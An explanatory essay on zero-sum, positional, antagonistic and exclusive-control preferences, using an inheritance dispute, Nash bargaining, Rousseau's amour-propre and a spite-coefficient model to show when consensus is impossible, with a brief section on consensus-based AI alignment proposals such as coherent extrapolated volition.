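# Zero-sum, positional and antagonistic preferences and the limits of agreement

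## What it takes for everyone to accept an outcome

Zero-sum, positional and antagonistic preferences set people against one another. A person may want to rank above his neighbours, to see a rival harmed, or to be the sole ruler of land that others also claim, and seemingly he can get his way only if someone else loses. Economists, game theorists and political philosophers study such preferences because they strain any arrangement that depends on consent, since whoever loses by a change has a reason to refuse it. The problem also arises in AI safety, where some researchers have proposed that a very powerful AI should act only in ways that everyone affected could accept.

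Whether everyone can accept an outcome depends partly on what people want and partly on what they would get by refusing. For example, Ruth and Daniel have inherited their mother's house. Each wants to live in it without the other, and neither can afford to buy the other out. They can agree that one of them takes it, or they can draw lots. If they don't agree, they go to court, and after two years a judge gives one of them the house, now heavily mortgaged to pay the lawyers.

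### Preferences, baselines and vetoes

A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes. Ruth prefers one outcome to another if she would pick it over the other. A *utility* is a number assigned to an outcome, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Lotteries give these numbers an exact meaning. Suppose Ruth's utility is 100 if she gets the house and 0 if the other heir gets it. If she thinks going to court is exactly as good as a lottery with a 30% chance that she gets the house and a 70% chance that the other heir does, then going to court has a utility of 30 for her.

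John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) uses numbers of this kind. It assumes that people can rank any two prospects, that their rankings are consistent, and that swapping equally desirable prospects inside a lottery doesn't change how desirable the lottery is. The zero and the unit of each person's scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a 30 for Ruth and a 30 for Daniel don't mean that the two would be equally unhappy. The numbers also reflect everything a person cares about, so if Daniel enjoyed Ruth's disappointment for its own sake, his utilities would already include that enjoyment.

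| Outcome | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth takes the house | 100 | 0 |
| Daniel takes the house | 0 | 100 |
| They toss a coin for it | 50 | 50 |
| They draw lots, with a 60% chance for Ruth | 60 | 40 |
| They go to court | 30 | 30 |

If the heirs reach no agreement, they go to court. That outcome is the *baseline*, which each heir compares with any offer. Each heir also has a *veto*, the power to block a settlement and send the case to court by refusing it. Daniel will veto a settlement that gives Ruth the house outright, because it is worth 0 to him and going to court is worth 30. He has no such reason to veto the coin toss.

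Moving from court to the coin toss is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one person better off by their own preferences and nobody worse off. The coin toss is also *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no further Pareto improvement is possible, because any other way of allotting the house helps one heir and hurts the other. But people won't necessarily accept an outcome because it is Pareto-optimal. Giving Ruth the whole house is Pareto-optimal too, and Daniel would still refuse it. Both heirs might also accept an outcome that isn't Pareto-optimal. If they hired a mediator whose fees left each of them at 40, both would prefer that to court, even though a plain coin toss would have given each of them 50. The economist Alvin Roth notes in a footnote to *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (1977) that being Pareto-optimal neither implies nor follows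 from being at least as good as the baseline for each person.

### Three meanings of "zero-sum"

People who call a dispute zero-sum may have any of three claims in mind, and only one of them settles whether agreement is possible.

The literal claim is that gains and losses sum to a constant. It holds for every way of allotting the house in the table, since the two utilities always add up to 100. But each scale has an arbitrary unit. If Ruth's scale ran from 0 to 200, the same settlements would have sums anywhere from 100 to 200, even though the dispute would be the same. So the claim has to be that *some* choice of units makes the sums constant.

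A looser claim is that no settlement is better for everyone than any other. This follows from a constant sum, because two people can't both gain if the total stays put. It doesn't require one. Imagine that the heirs could not draw lots and had only three options: Ruth alone, Daniel alone, or alternate years, worth 70 to Ruth and 60 to Daniel. The sums are 100, 100 and 130, and no change of units evens them out, yet no option is better for both heirs than another. (Let them toss a coin again and this stops being true, since both would rather alternate than toss.)

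Consent depends on whether some outcome is better for everyone than the baseline, which is what happens if they refuse. In the original dispute the baseline is court, and some settlements are better than court for both heirs. A court fight wastes 40 of the 100 points the heirs could have shared, and a coin toss gives each of them 20 points more than court does. Any lottery that gives Ruth more than a 30% chance and less than a 70% chance is also better than court for both. No settlement in the table is better for both heirs than any other, and the sums are constant, but this holds only if court is not counted as a settlement.

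The baseline changes if the mother's will directs the executor to toss a coin for the house, at no cost to anyone, should the heirs not agree within a month. (This is a small case of what bargaining theorists would call a random-dictator baseline, where failure to agree lets one randomly chosen party decide.) The baseline is now 50 for each heir. Any settlement that gives one heir more than 50 leaves the other with less than 50, so no settlement is better than the baseline for both. Ruth and Daniel still want what they wanted before, but what they can expect if they don't agree has changed.

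No outcome beats the new baseline for both heirs, even though some outcomes, such as burning the house down, are much worse for both than others. A deadlock therefore doesn't show that the parties' interests are opposed in every respect, since they may agree about many options that nobody would have chosen anyway.

### Why a consensus rule falls back on the baseline

A *consensus scheme* is a rule for choosing outcomes that requires, or at least aims at, acceptance by everyone concerned. The strict kind gives each person a veto. If the heirs use it after the will has introduced the free coin toss, every proposal that differs from this baseline makes at least one heir worse off, and that heir blocks it. For example, if somebody proposes a lottery with a 60% chance for Ruth, Daniel refuses because he would drop from 50 to 40. Ruth likewise refuses any lottery that favors Daniel. Blocking a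 proposal brings the coin toss, so the heirs end up where they would have been without the rule.

The outcome therefore depends largely on the choice of baseline. Suppose Ruth already lives in the house and the law lets her stay for free until she and Daniel agree on something else. The baseline is 100 for her and 0 for him. They have one veto each, which looks even-handed, but any concession to Daniel would leave Ruth worse off, and she can block it for as long as she likes. Agreement gets harder with more people, because a settlement among a hundred heirs has to avoid a hundred vetoes.

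When several settlements beat the baseline, the heirs still have to pick one. The standard choice, from Nash's paper, is the *Nash bargaining solution*, the settlement with the largest product of each person's gains over the baseline. With court as the baseline, the coin toss gives gains of 20 and 20, and a product of 400. A 60% lottery for Ruth gives 30 times 10, which is 300, and a 70% lottery gives 40 times 0, which is 0, so the heirs choose the coin toss.

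The answer also depends on the baseline here. If Ruth could live in the house during the lawsuit, going to court might be worth 50 to her and 10 to Daniel. The product of their gains is now largest with a lottery that gives Ruth a 70% chance of getting the house, since both heirs then gain 20. Ruth gets a better deal because she would do better if talks broke down, even though neither heir's desire for the house has changed.

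Nash derived the rule of maximizing the product of the parties' gains from four conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet. The bargain should not depend on the units of anyone's utility scale, and no other available settlement should be better for both parties. If their positions are mirror images, they should gain equally. If some settlements they would have passed over become unavailable, their choice should stay the same. Only the product rule meets all four conditions. The proof first rescales the two utilities so that the settlement with the largest product gives each person a gain of exactly 1. No available settlement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery that mixed a little of it with the chosen settlement would have a larger product. So all the available settlements fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which a gain of 1 each is the only equal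 settlement that can't be improved for both people. By the fourth condition, removing the extra settlements doesn't change that choice.

Roth later showed that the same formula follows if one replaces the condition against waste with a requirement that each party end up strictly above the baseline, and keeps the other conditions. This suggests how much of the theory depends on there being an outcome that every party prefers to the baseline.

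With the executor's free coin toss as the baseline, every settlement that leaves one heir better off leaves the other worse off. The product of their gains is then negative, so the best available score is the baseline's own zero. Outcomes that are worse for both must also be excluded. If burning the house down is worth 0 to each heir, both "gains" are minus 50 and their product is 2,500, higher than for any other outcome. Nash avoids this by considering only outcomes where nobody falls below the baseline. A change that helps Ruth and leaves Daniel exactly where he was is a Pareto improvement, but its product is zero, the same as for doing nothing. Nash restricted his theory to situations in which both people could gain. He counted a lottery over who gains as an agreement, which is why the theory covers a house that nobody can divide.

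There is some evidence that people find the product rule natural where it applies. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked American adults to pick the best compromise among three health-care proposals, each of which would help three equally large groups by different amounts. In one case, a proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by 1 dollar for one group and 101 dollars for each of the others, while another would save every group 51 dollars. The lopsided proposal has the larger sum of savings, 203 to 153, but the even one has a much larger product. Where the two methods disagreed and participants saw only the numbers, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% the sum, with a third expected from guessing. Charts raised the product's share to between 67% and 76%. The participants without charts were probably somewhat confused, since only 42% of them chose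 the right option even when both methods agreed on it. Every proposal left every group at least slightly better off, so the experiment is little evidence of what people think should happen when there are no gains to share.

### Consensus schemes for AI

The main reason to want a consensus scheme for AI is the fear that whoever controls a very powerful system could use it to impose their aims on everybody else. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, want AI systems to approximate the agreements that people with different values would reach under fair conditions, with each person better off than under their best outside option. They suggest measuring this by the Nash product of everyone's gains over a non-cooperative baseline, while allowing the AI to use simpler stand-ins, such as simulated bargaining or ready-made rules, when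 working out the ideal agreement would take too many resources. Another reason is to keep people from fighting over the technology. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers an AI owned jointly by several parties, and argues that they are more likely to cooperate if bargaining over its behaviour is easy, and may otherwise go their own ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had both worries. He thought the programmers of such a system deserved no larger vote than anyone else, and he wanted a goal for it that would give nobody a motive to fight over how it starts out.

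Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), was that the AI should do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. He illustrated *extrapolated* with a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. If the diamond is in box B, there is a good sense in which the man wants box B. *Coherent* refers to agreement among the resulting wishes, though Yudkowsky did not propose giving each person a veto. A strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one of 60%, and preventing something should generally take less agreement than bringing something specific about. In the same essay he doubted these rules, because a demand for near-unanimity could make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. *Positive Alignment* (2026) questions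 the premise of CEV, declining to assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. Under CEV, the AI should not act where wishes fail to cohere. Arbital's explanatory wiki page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of an AI that stops people from being turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone would want, but doesn't interfere with their pizza toppings. If Ruth and Daniel both still wanted the house after such reflection, and nobody else's wishes decided the matter, the AI would not intervene and they would go to court.

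## Positional, antagonistic and exclusive preferences defined

Ruth and Daniel each want the house to themselves, and the utilities in their dispute would be the same whatever their reasons. The reasons matter when somebody proposes a new settlement. If Ruth only needs somewhere to live, she may be just as happy with a flat of her own. If she wants a better home than Daniel's, the flat will do only if he ends up with something worse. If she wants Daniel to be homeless, or can't bear anyone else owning their mother's house, the flat won't help.

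A *positional preference* is about how one's own holdings or standing compare with those of others. An *antagonistic preference* is a wish, held for its own sake, that another person fare badly or be subordinated. An *exclusive-control preference* is a wish to be the only one who holds or governs a particular thing. A demand for a particular house could come from any of these preferences, and a person may have more than one at once.

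It also matters whether someone wants a thing for its own sake or as a means to something else, because another means might satisfy them. One way to find out is to imagine that they already have what the thing was supposed to bring, and ask whether they would still want it. Suppose Ruth wants to be richer than her neighbours because only the richest families on her street can get their children into the good school. If she would stop caring about her neighbours' money once the school admitted every child, she wants to be richer only as a means.

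### Two meanings of "positional good"

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term *positional good* in his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it precisely. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs the meaning from Hirsch's examples. On this reading, positional goods are scarce goods whose supply can grow little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least for some years. The limit can be physical, as with old master paintings and natural landscapes, or social. A status symbol loses its appeal as more people own it, and an "undiscovered" holiday spot stops being one when enough tourists find it, even if it is as beautiful as before.

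Whether someone gets one of these goods depends on their position relative to other people. If two houses are for sale in a pleasant suburb, they go to the two households that are willing and able to pay the most. If everyone's income doubled, the same two households would still outbid the rest. Economic growth can't give every family a cottage on the same lake, though it can put a washing machine in every home.

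The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift gave the term a different meaning in a 2006 paper. They defined a positional good as one whose absolute value to its possessors depends on their place in the distribution of that good. This definition already appears in Brighouse's blog post *More on Positional Goods* (2004), which announced the paper. Their main examples are education, legal representation and political influence. A master's degree helps its holder get a job partly because other applicants don't have one. If they all get one, she loses that advantage, though she knows as much as before. Brighouse and Swift consider even health partly positional, since healthier people do better in the competition for jobs.

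A beachfront house can be positional in both senses. In Hirsch's sense it is positional because nobody can make more coastline, so who gets it depends on relative income, even if every buyer only wants to swim. In Brighouse and Swift's sense it is positional only to the extent that it loses value for its owner when her peers get beachfront houses too. An ordinary degree is positional in their sense but not in Hirsch's, because universities can always award more.

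Neither definition describes a preference. A swimmer may have to outbid other people for a beach house without caring how she compares with them. Someone who wants a larger house than his neighbours does care about the comparison, even though builders could put up as many large houses as people want. Most goods also have some value that doesn't depend on comparison. A house, for example, keeps out the rain whatever the neighbours own.

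Comparison can affect people's enjoyment without giving them a positional preference. Tyssedal gives the example of a listener who enjoys her headphones less after trying a better pair. The economist Robert Frank would count such headphones as positional goods, because he defines the term by how much a good's value depends on comparison with others in its category. But the listener would be just as disappointed if she had tried the better pair in a shop and nobody owned it, because she cares about the sound and not her place among headphone owners.

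### Why rivalry over rank is win-lose

Hirsch called positional competition a zero-sum game, and Brighouse and Swift wrote that positional goods have a "zero-sum aspect". In *A Losing Game*, the philosopher Yvette Drissen (2023) argues that the label fits Hirsch's goods but hardly ever fits Brighouse and Swift's. With Hirsch's goods, such as plots on a beach, one buyer gets the last plot, another goes without, and the number of plots stays the same. Tyssedal points out that this is only roughly right, since the supply of many such goods is not completely fixed. Brighouse and Swift are concerned with what a good is worth to people, and one person's gain in value need not equal another's loss.

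Drissen's main example is a contest between Ana and Ben for the leadership of their political party, which Ana wins. For the contest to be zero-sum, Ben would have to lose exactly as much as Ana gains. But leading the party may have been Ana's lifelong dream, while Ben wanted the job only mildly, in which case she gains more than he loses. Drissen gets the same result if value is something objective, such as power. Ana gains power, while Ben keeps the job he had and is lower only in comparison with her, so his loss need not match her gain. In other cases the losers lose more than the winners gain. When rich households compete for bigger houses, the winners gain a little prestige, while rising prices may force poorer people out of the neighbourhood.

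Drissen therefore proposes to call these contests *win-lose*. One side can gain only if another loses, but if Ana gains 5, Ben might lose 1 or 10. The amounts can change an outsider's judgment of the contest. Drissen considers a moral view that gives double weight to losses by the worse off. If a well-off person gains 5 and a poor person loses 5, the loss counts as 10, so the contest is unacceptable under this view. If the poor person loses only 1, the loss counts as 2, so the contest is acceptable. In both cases, the poor person would block the change if they had a veto.

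Drissen grants that status, power and prestige are arguably zero-sum when considered entirely by themselves. If ten party members rank from first to tenth, their ranks add up to 55 in any order, so Ana can move up only if others move down by the same total. But to consider status by itself, one must ignore everybody except the direct competitors, assume that they care equally about status, and leave out whatever else the job brings them. In real life status comes attached to a job, a house or a car, which people also value for other reasons. Her objection to the zero-sum label seems right where consent is concerned, because Ben will judge Ana's promotion by everything it does to his life, which a sum of ranks doesn't measure.

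Her case against the label requires comparing Ana's gain with Ben's loss, and she sets aside the long dispute over how anyone could measure this. Utilities of the kind Nash used don't allow the comparison. If Ana and Ben each get 100 for winning and 0 for losing, as Ruth and Daniel did, the contest counts as zero-sum however much more Ana wants the job. "Win-lose" avoids this difficulty because applying it only requires knowing which outcome each person prefers.

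Drissen goes too far, though, in calling positional competition *necessarily* win-lose, at least if gains and losses are a matter of preference. If Ben doesn't care who leads the party, Ana's promotion is a Pareto improvement, since it leaves him no worse off. The contest is win-lose only between people who both want the rank, and even they may both prefer a short, cheap campaign to a long, expensive one with the same result. Hirsch thought that competition for position was wasteful, and compared it to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better.

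### Rank and distance

In *Positional Goods and the Size of Inequality*, Tammy Harel Ben Shahar (2018) distinguishes between ordinal and cardinal positional goods. With an *ordinal* good, only the order of the holders matters. If the party chooses its best-qualified candidate, Ben loses whether his qualifications are slightly worse than Ana's or much worse. With a *cardinal* good, the size of the gap matters too. Money is a cardinal good in a housing market, because what a family can afford depends on how much others can bid. If a richer family becomes much richer, it may outbid them for more homes, even though the order of incomes stays the same.

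Preferences differ in the same way. Suppose Nora earns 40,000 a year and her brother earns 90,000. If his pay falls to 60,000, she still earns less than he does. An ordinal preference about income would leave her as dissatisfied as before, but if her preference is cardinal, she is now better off. *Cardinal Sins?*, which is about spending meant to impress others, finds that the effects of inequality depend on whether people care about their rank or about their distance from others. In *Wage inequality, labor income taxes, and the notion of social status*, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2019) consider income taxes as a way to reduce such spending and find that inequality and taxation are substitutes when status is ordinal, but not necessarily when it is cardinal.

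A cardinal preference also gives the parties more to bargain with. Nora's brother can partly satisfy hers by giving up 1,000, and satisfy it further by giving up 10,000. If she cares only about rank, nothing he gives up matters to her until she has caught up with him. Until then, he can only offer her a chance of the higher rank, for instance through a lottery.

### Being above others and not being below them

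Let *x* be what Ruth has and *y* what Daniel has. Ruth wants *superiority* if she wants to have more than Daniel (*x* > *y*), and *parity* if she only wants to have no less than he does (*x* ≥ *y*). If both heirs want parity, they can both get it by having the same amount. If both want superiority, at least one must fail. Their desires also clash if Ruth wants superiority and Daniel wants parity. One person who insists on having more than the rest can therefore create conflict in a group that would otherwise have been content with equality.

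Everyone can have parity, but not everyone will necessarily accept a move towards it. If Ruth starts out with more than Daniel, she may have to give up money or comfort that she values to reach parity, even if she has no wish to be above him.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave the classic account of how people come to want superiority. He distinguished *amour de soi*, a concern for one's own preservation and well-being, from *amour-propre*, a concern for how one counts in the eyes of others. Food satisfies hunger however well other people eat, but esteem depends on comparison. Frederick Neuhouser (2016), in *Rousseau e a pulsão humana por reconhecimento (amour propre)*, explains that amour-propre is relative to other people in two ways. People moved by it want a certain standing compared with others, and they can find that standing only in others' opinions.

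Neuhouser notes that a desire for standing relative to others can be a desire for equal standing, as when someone wants the respect due to any human being and is willing to grant everybody else the same respect. Nicholas Dent argues in *Rousseau on Amour-Propre* that amour-propre directs people to claim simply the rank of a human being, and that claiming this rank rules out subjecting others. If Neuhouser and Dent are right, amour-propre can be a desire for equal standing, which everyone can satisfy at once.

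According to Neuhouser, the trouble starts because people easily take doing well to mean doing better than others. Esteem then becomes scarce, since not everybody can come first, and those who do can't rest because their rivals are trying to overtake them. People also gain a motive for harm that they would otherwise lack, since they can improve their relative standing by making somebody else's life worse. Rousseau believed that upbringing and institutions shape amour-propre, the desire for recognition, and that it need not take this form. He looked for a society in which it would be compatible with everyone's freedom and happiness.

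Equal respect might not satisfy the desire for recognition. According to a review of Neuhouser's *Rousseau's Theodicy of Self-Love* (2008), he reads Rousseau as saying that people also want others to recognise them as the best at something, and want the person they love to value them above everyone else. Laws that treat everybody alike can't provide this. But wanting to come first doesn't always put people in conflict. Two people who each want to come first with their own spouse can both succeed, because they want this from different people.

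### Rank as a means

Many people who seek rank probably want it as a means to something else. In Brighouse and Swift's main examples, people want education partly to get jobs, and good lawyers to win cases. A mother who wants her son to attend a better school than the neighbours' children may wish the neighbours no harm and may not care how she compares with them. But in laboratory contests, many people pay to outrank others even when the higher rank brings no prize, which suggests that they want rank for its own sake.

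Even when people want rank only as a means, their conflict may continue if the end is scarce. Tyssedal imagines a society of ten people with three attractive jobs, which go to the three people with the most education. Narrowing the gaps in education without changing the order leaves the same three people in those jobs. If everyone has the same education, employers can't use it to choose between them and will choose in some other way, and seven people will still not get an attractive job. Tyssedal uses the example to reject Brighouse and Swift's claim that taking a positional good away from those who have most of it always benefits, in some respect, those who have less.

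The example also helps show when a substitute for rank will work. If the seven wanted the attractive jobs for the pay, higher pay in other jobs might satisfy them. If they wanted respect, they might get it from colleagues who treated them as equals, a kind of respect everyone can have. But if they wanted the work itself, ending the competition for degrees would only make them compete for it in another way.

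The desire for safety is harder to classify. A ruler may want a stronger army than his neighbours' because he is afraid of them. A guarantee against attack would serve him just as well if he trusted it. If he doesn't, he will insist on superiority as stubbornly as a ruler who enjoys it for its own sake.

### Wanting other people to fare badly

An antagonistic preference for someone else's failure would remain even if the person who holds it already had what they would gain from it. Wanting to win a game of chess is not antagonistic, even though the opponent has to lose. An applicant's hope that the other candidates will interview badly is not antagonistic either, if all he wants is the job. The player and the applicant care about someone else's failure only because of what it brings them.

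Suppose Ruth has won the house and Daniel wants it to burn down. At least five motives could be behind this, and what would bring the wish to an end is different for each. (People often use the words more loosely than the table does.)

| Motive | What Daniel wants | What might end the wish without harming Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Envy | Ruth's house to be no better than his | An equally good house for himself |
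| Spite | Ruth to lose, even at a cost to himself | Nothing that he could receive, unless it made him give up his grudge |
| Sadism | Ruth to suffer, because he enjoys it | A convincing pretence, if he only wants the enjoyment |
| Desire to dominate | Ruth to depend on his permission | Some other source of esteem, if that is why he wants power |
| Retributive conviction | Ruth to suffer because she forged the will | Proof that she didn't forge it |

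By this test, envy is closer to a positional preference than to an antagonistic one, since Daniel stops caring once the gap closes. It can still obstruct an agreement, because burning down Ruth's house would also close the gap, and would usually cost less than giving Daniel a better one.

Some cases that look like cruelty may come from a desire for superiority. In a passage that Neuhouser quotes, Rousseau describes people who value what they have only because others lack it. They would stop being happy if those others stopped being miserable, even if their own lives stayed the same. They may simply want a high place, which they have only because other people are poor. If they care only about rank, they have no reason to make the poor still poorer once the ranking is secure. If they care about how far above the poor they are, they gain from every further loss to the poor, and an observer would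 find it hard to distinguish them from people who act out of spite.

Spite and sadism can lead to different choices when the victim doesn't notice the loss. Suppose Ruth is about to inherit some money she has never heard of, and Daniel can secretly have it sent to someone else. If he is spiteful, he may do so because it leaves her worse off. If he is a sadist, he has nothing to gain from it, since Ruth won't suffer. A sadist also may not care who the victim is, whereas a grudge is usually against a particular person.

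Someone can want to dominate another person without wanting them to suffer. Daniel might let Ruth live comfortably in the house, on the understanding that he can put her out whenever he likes. She fares well but is subordinate to him, so the definition of an antagonistic preference covers subordination as well as faring badly. Wanting to dominate also goes further than wanting to be superior. In Neuhouser's account of Rousseau, people at first wanted only to be the best singer or the most beautiful, which gave them no power over anyone. As they came to depend on one another for their living, they could win more lasting recognition by subjugating others.

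Neuhouser takes Rousseau to imply that people rarely, if ever, subjugate others for purely economic reasons, because ruling over someone also confirms the ruler's high standing. If so, a master might refuse to give up his servants even for as much money as they earn him, because he would lose that standing. Rousseau also observed that a master who depends on the opinion of those he rules has to keep adapting himself to them. Another source of esteem could appeal to such a master, but not to one who simply wants control.

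The belief that wrongdoers must suffer is antagonistic only if the person wants the suffering for its own sake. Someone who supports prison because it deters theft would give it up if a painless method worked equally well, but a retributivist, who believes that thieves deserve to suffer, would not. Retributivism resembles spite in wanting the suffering itself, but it depends on the facts of the case. If Daniel wants Ruth punished for forging a will and then learns that the will was genuine, he no longer has a reason to want her punished. He may also think that he would deserve the same punishment if he had forged a will. Since he regards punishment as a matter of justice, he may see an offer of money to drop the demand as a bribe.

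Revenge isn't always of this kind. In Neuhouser's illustration of Rousseau's view, someone steals a man's fruit, and the man seeks revenge less because he is hungry than because the theft has wounded his amour-propre. A public apology might restore the respect he feels he has lost. A strict retributivist would still want the thief to suffer after the apology, and would want the same if the fruit had belonged to a stranger.

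All these wishes are about what happens to somebody else. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called such wishes *external preferences*, and they include kind ones too, such as a parent's hope that a child will be happy.

### Wanting to be the only one

People often fight over a thing because there isn't enough of it. One of Hirsch's examples is the foreshore that gives access to the sea. Tyssedal points out that people value it for the sea, not for how their share compares with other people's. If there were enough shore for everybody, a swimmer would have no reason to mind other people having some, but someone with an exclusive-control preference would still mind.

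We can tell the two apart by imagining that Daniel could have an exact copy of the house on the plot next door. If that would settle the matter, the problem was scarcity. If it wouldn't, Ruth may want to be the only owner, or Daniel may want this particular house because their mother lived in it, much as a collector wants a painting because Rembrandt himself painted it. In the second case, the copy fails because it doesn't give Daniel what he wants, and Ruth may have no objection to his owning the copy.

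Ruth might object to Daniel staying in the original house whenever she was away, even if he left no trace, because she wants privacy or fears he would later claim the house as his own. If she would still object without those worries, she wants exclusivity for its own sake.

A traveller who likes an undiscovered holiday spot because it is quiet can share it with any number of people, as long as they come on other days. If she likes it because nobody else has been there, every visitor spoils it for her, including those she never sees. In his account of social scarcity, Hirsch distinguished cases where crowding makes a place less enjoyable from cases where people enjoy the scarcity itself.

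Exclusive ownership can also be a means to status. Someone who owns the only Rembrandt in town might be willing to share it if he could get status another way, such as by becoming mayor, but not if he wants exclusive ownership for its own sake.

Control raises a further difficulty because two people can't both have the final say over the same decision. Hirsch thought people enjoy leadership less when they share it. But a person may want sole control only to prevent certain uses of something. Suppose a government claims a hill on its border because guns placed there could reach its towns. If it trusted a ban on guns there, it might let the neighbouring country keep the hill. A government that claims the hill because it believes no other nation has the right to rule it would still object.

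Rousseau, in *A Discourse on the Origin of Inequality*, wrote that the real founder of civil society was the first man who enclosed a piece of ground and said "This is mine". We can't tell from the fence alone whether he wanted to be sure of his crops or wanted the land to belong to nobody else. A neighbour could have found out by offering to guarantee him the whole harvest every year in exchange for joint ownership of the field. If the man wanted only the crops, and trusted the guarantee, he would have had no reason to refuse.

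## When opposed preferences leave no shared gain

Ruth and Daniel could settle because court was bad for both of them. They disagreed only about a house, and neither minded if the other's life went well. When people do mind, somebody may refuse even a change that improves everybody's life. A little algebra shows how strong the ill will has to be before no change is acceptable to both sides.

### Two people who wish each other ill

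Suppose that Ana and Ben, the rivals for the party leadership, have come to resent each other. Let a person's *welfare* be how well their own life goes, leaving aside their feelings about anyone else's. Their utilities, which determine what they will accept, also reflect the resentment:

- Ana's utility = Ana's welfare − *a* × Ben's welfare
- Ben's utility = Ben's welfare − *b* × Ana's welfare

The number *a* is the most welfare Ana would give up to reduce Ben's welfare by one unit. If it is 0.5, she would give up to half a unit of her own. If it is 0, she doesn't care how he fares.

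When *a* is between 0 and 1, the formula also fits someone who bears Ben no malice but wants to be ahead of him. It is equivalent to her putting a weight of 1 − *a* on her own welfare and a weight of *a* on the gap between them. At 1, she cares only about the gap. Above 1, she would accept falling further behind Ben as long as he lost enough, which is hard to explain as a desire to be ahead.

Suppose a change adds *x* to Ana's welfare and *y* to Ben's, where either number may be negative. Ana prefers the change if *x* is greater than *a* times *y*. Ben prefers it if *y* is greater than *b* times *x*. Assume for now that *a* and *b* are both positive.

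If a change improves only one person's life, the other person will refuse it, because it helps their rival without helping them.

If both lives improve, Ana needs the ratio *x*/*y* to be greater than *a*, and Ben needs it to be less than 1/*b*. A ratio can satisfy both only if *a* is less than 1/*b*, that is, if *ab* is less than 1.

If both lives get worse, with Ana losing *p* and Ben losing *q*, the inequalities reverse. Ana prefers this change if *p*/*q* is less than *a*, because Ben's loss then more than makes up for her own. Ben prefers it if *p*/*q* is greater than 1/*b*. Both conditions can hold only if *ab* is greater than 1.

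When *ab* is exactly 1, neither kind of change exists, and no change makes both Ana and Ben better off. The table gives the effect on Ana's utility first, then on Ben's.

| Coefficients | *ab* | Both gain 10 in welfare | Ana gains 10, Ben gains 4 | Both lose 10 in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = *b* = 0.5 | 0.25 | +5, +5 | +8, −1 | −5, −5 |
| *a* = *b* = 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | +6, −6 | 0, 0 |
| *a* = *b* = 1.5 | 2.25 | −5, −5 | +4, −11 | +5, +5 |
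| *a* = 2, *b* = 0.5 | 1 | −10, +5 | +2, −1 | +10, −5 |

Suppose Ana and Ben each judge a change by their own gain minus 0.5 times the other's. Both welcome a change that adds 10 to each person's welfare. But Ben turns down a change that would add 4 to his welfare, because it adds 10 to Ana's. They agree only on changes where neither gains more than twice as much as the other.

If each person gives the other's losses the same weight as their own gains (a weight of 1), any utility one gains, the other loses. If each weight is 1.5, both would refuse an equal material gain and agree to an equal material loss.

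The last row shows that deadlock depends on the product *ab*, not on the size of either number. Ana is very spiteful and Ben only mildly so, yet they are as deadlocked as the pair with 1 each. Adding Ana's utility to *a* times Ben's cancels out Ben's welfare and leaves (1 − *ab*) times Ana's welfare, which is always zero when *ab* is 1. In the last row, where *a* = 2, Ana's utility plus twice Ben's is therefore zero whatever happens.

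None of this requires a common measure of the two people's welfare. If we count Ben's welfare in units half as large, his numbers double, so *a* halves, *b* doubles, and their product stays the same. The pair with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5 is the same as the pair with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, except that Ben's welfare is counted in units twice as large.

It also follows that one person's spite alone can't rule out shared gains. If Ben bears no grudge, *b* is 0 and so is *ab*, however much Ana hates him. But with *a* = 10, Ana will agree only if her own welfare rises by more than 10 units for every unit Ben gains.

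An *ab* below 1 means that some joint rise in welfare would please them both, but such a rise may not be possible. If they are dividing a cake, for example, they can't both have more of it, even if neither bears the other any ill will. An *ab* above 1 is more worrying, because some joint loss would please them both, and joint losses are usually easier to arrange than joint gains. A strict consensus scheme that takes people's preferences as they stand would have to let the pair with 1.5 each ruin each other, since both consent.

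Green (2019) studies a general version of this problem in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*. He considers welfare criteria that combine people's subjective preferences with some notion of their objective interests, and gives conditions under which such a criterion ranks outcomes as unanimous preference does. In Ana and Ben's case, unanimous preference and welfare rank outcomes the same way when *ab* is below 1, because anything they both prefer then raises the welfare of both. When *ab* is above 1, the two rankings are always opposed.

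### Edgeworth's coefficient of sympathy

The idea of putting a number on one person's concern for another goes back at least to the economist Francis Edgeworth. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), he mostly treats bargainers as self-interested, but in a footnote he supposes that they have some sympathy with each other's interests. A bargainer whose own utility is P, and whose partner's is Π, then tries to maximise P + λΠ, where λ is a "coefficient of effective sympathy".

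Edgeworth's contract curve is the set of settlements that the two parties would not both agree to change. He noted that settlements along it "lie in a reverse order of desirability for each party", so the two agree to reach the curve but disagree about where on it to stop. He concluded that sympathy shortens the curve, which narrows to the settlement with the greatest total utility as each party gives more weight to the other's utility. If both weight the other's utility equally with their own, they are maximising the same sum and so prefer the same settlement.

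The footnote deals only with sympathy. Ana's *a* is Edgeworth's λ with a minus sign, which reverses the effect. As two people resent each other more, they can agree on fewer changes, so more outcomes become Pareto-optimal. When *ab* reaches 1, every outcome is Pareto-optimal, including ones that leave both of them miserable.

Later economists asked what happens when people care about each other's *utility* and not just their welfare. If Ana and Ben care about each other this way, her utility depends on his, which depends on hers, and so on without end. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied when such a system yields definite preferences over who gets what, using matrices in which each person's own entry outweighs the entries for others.

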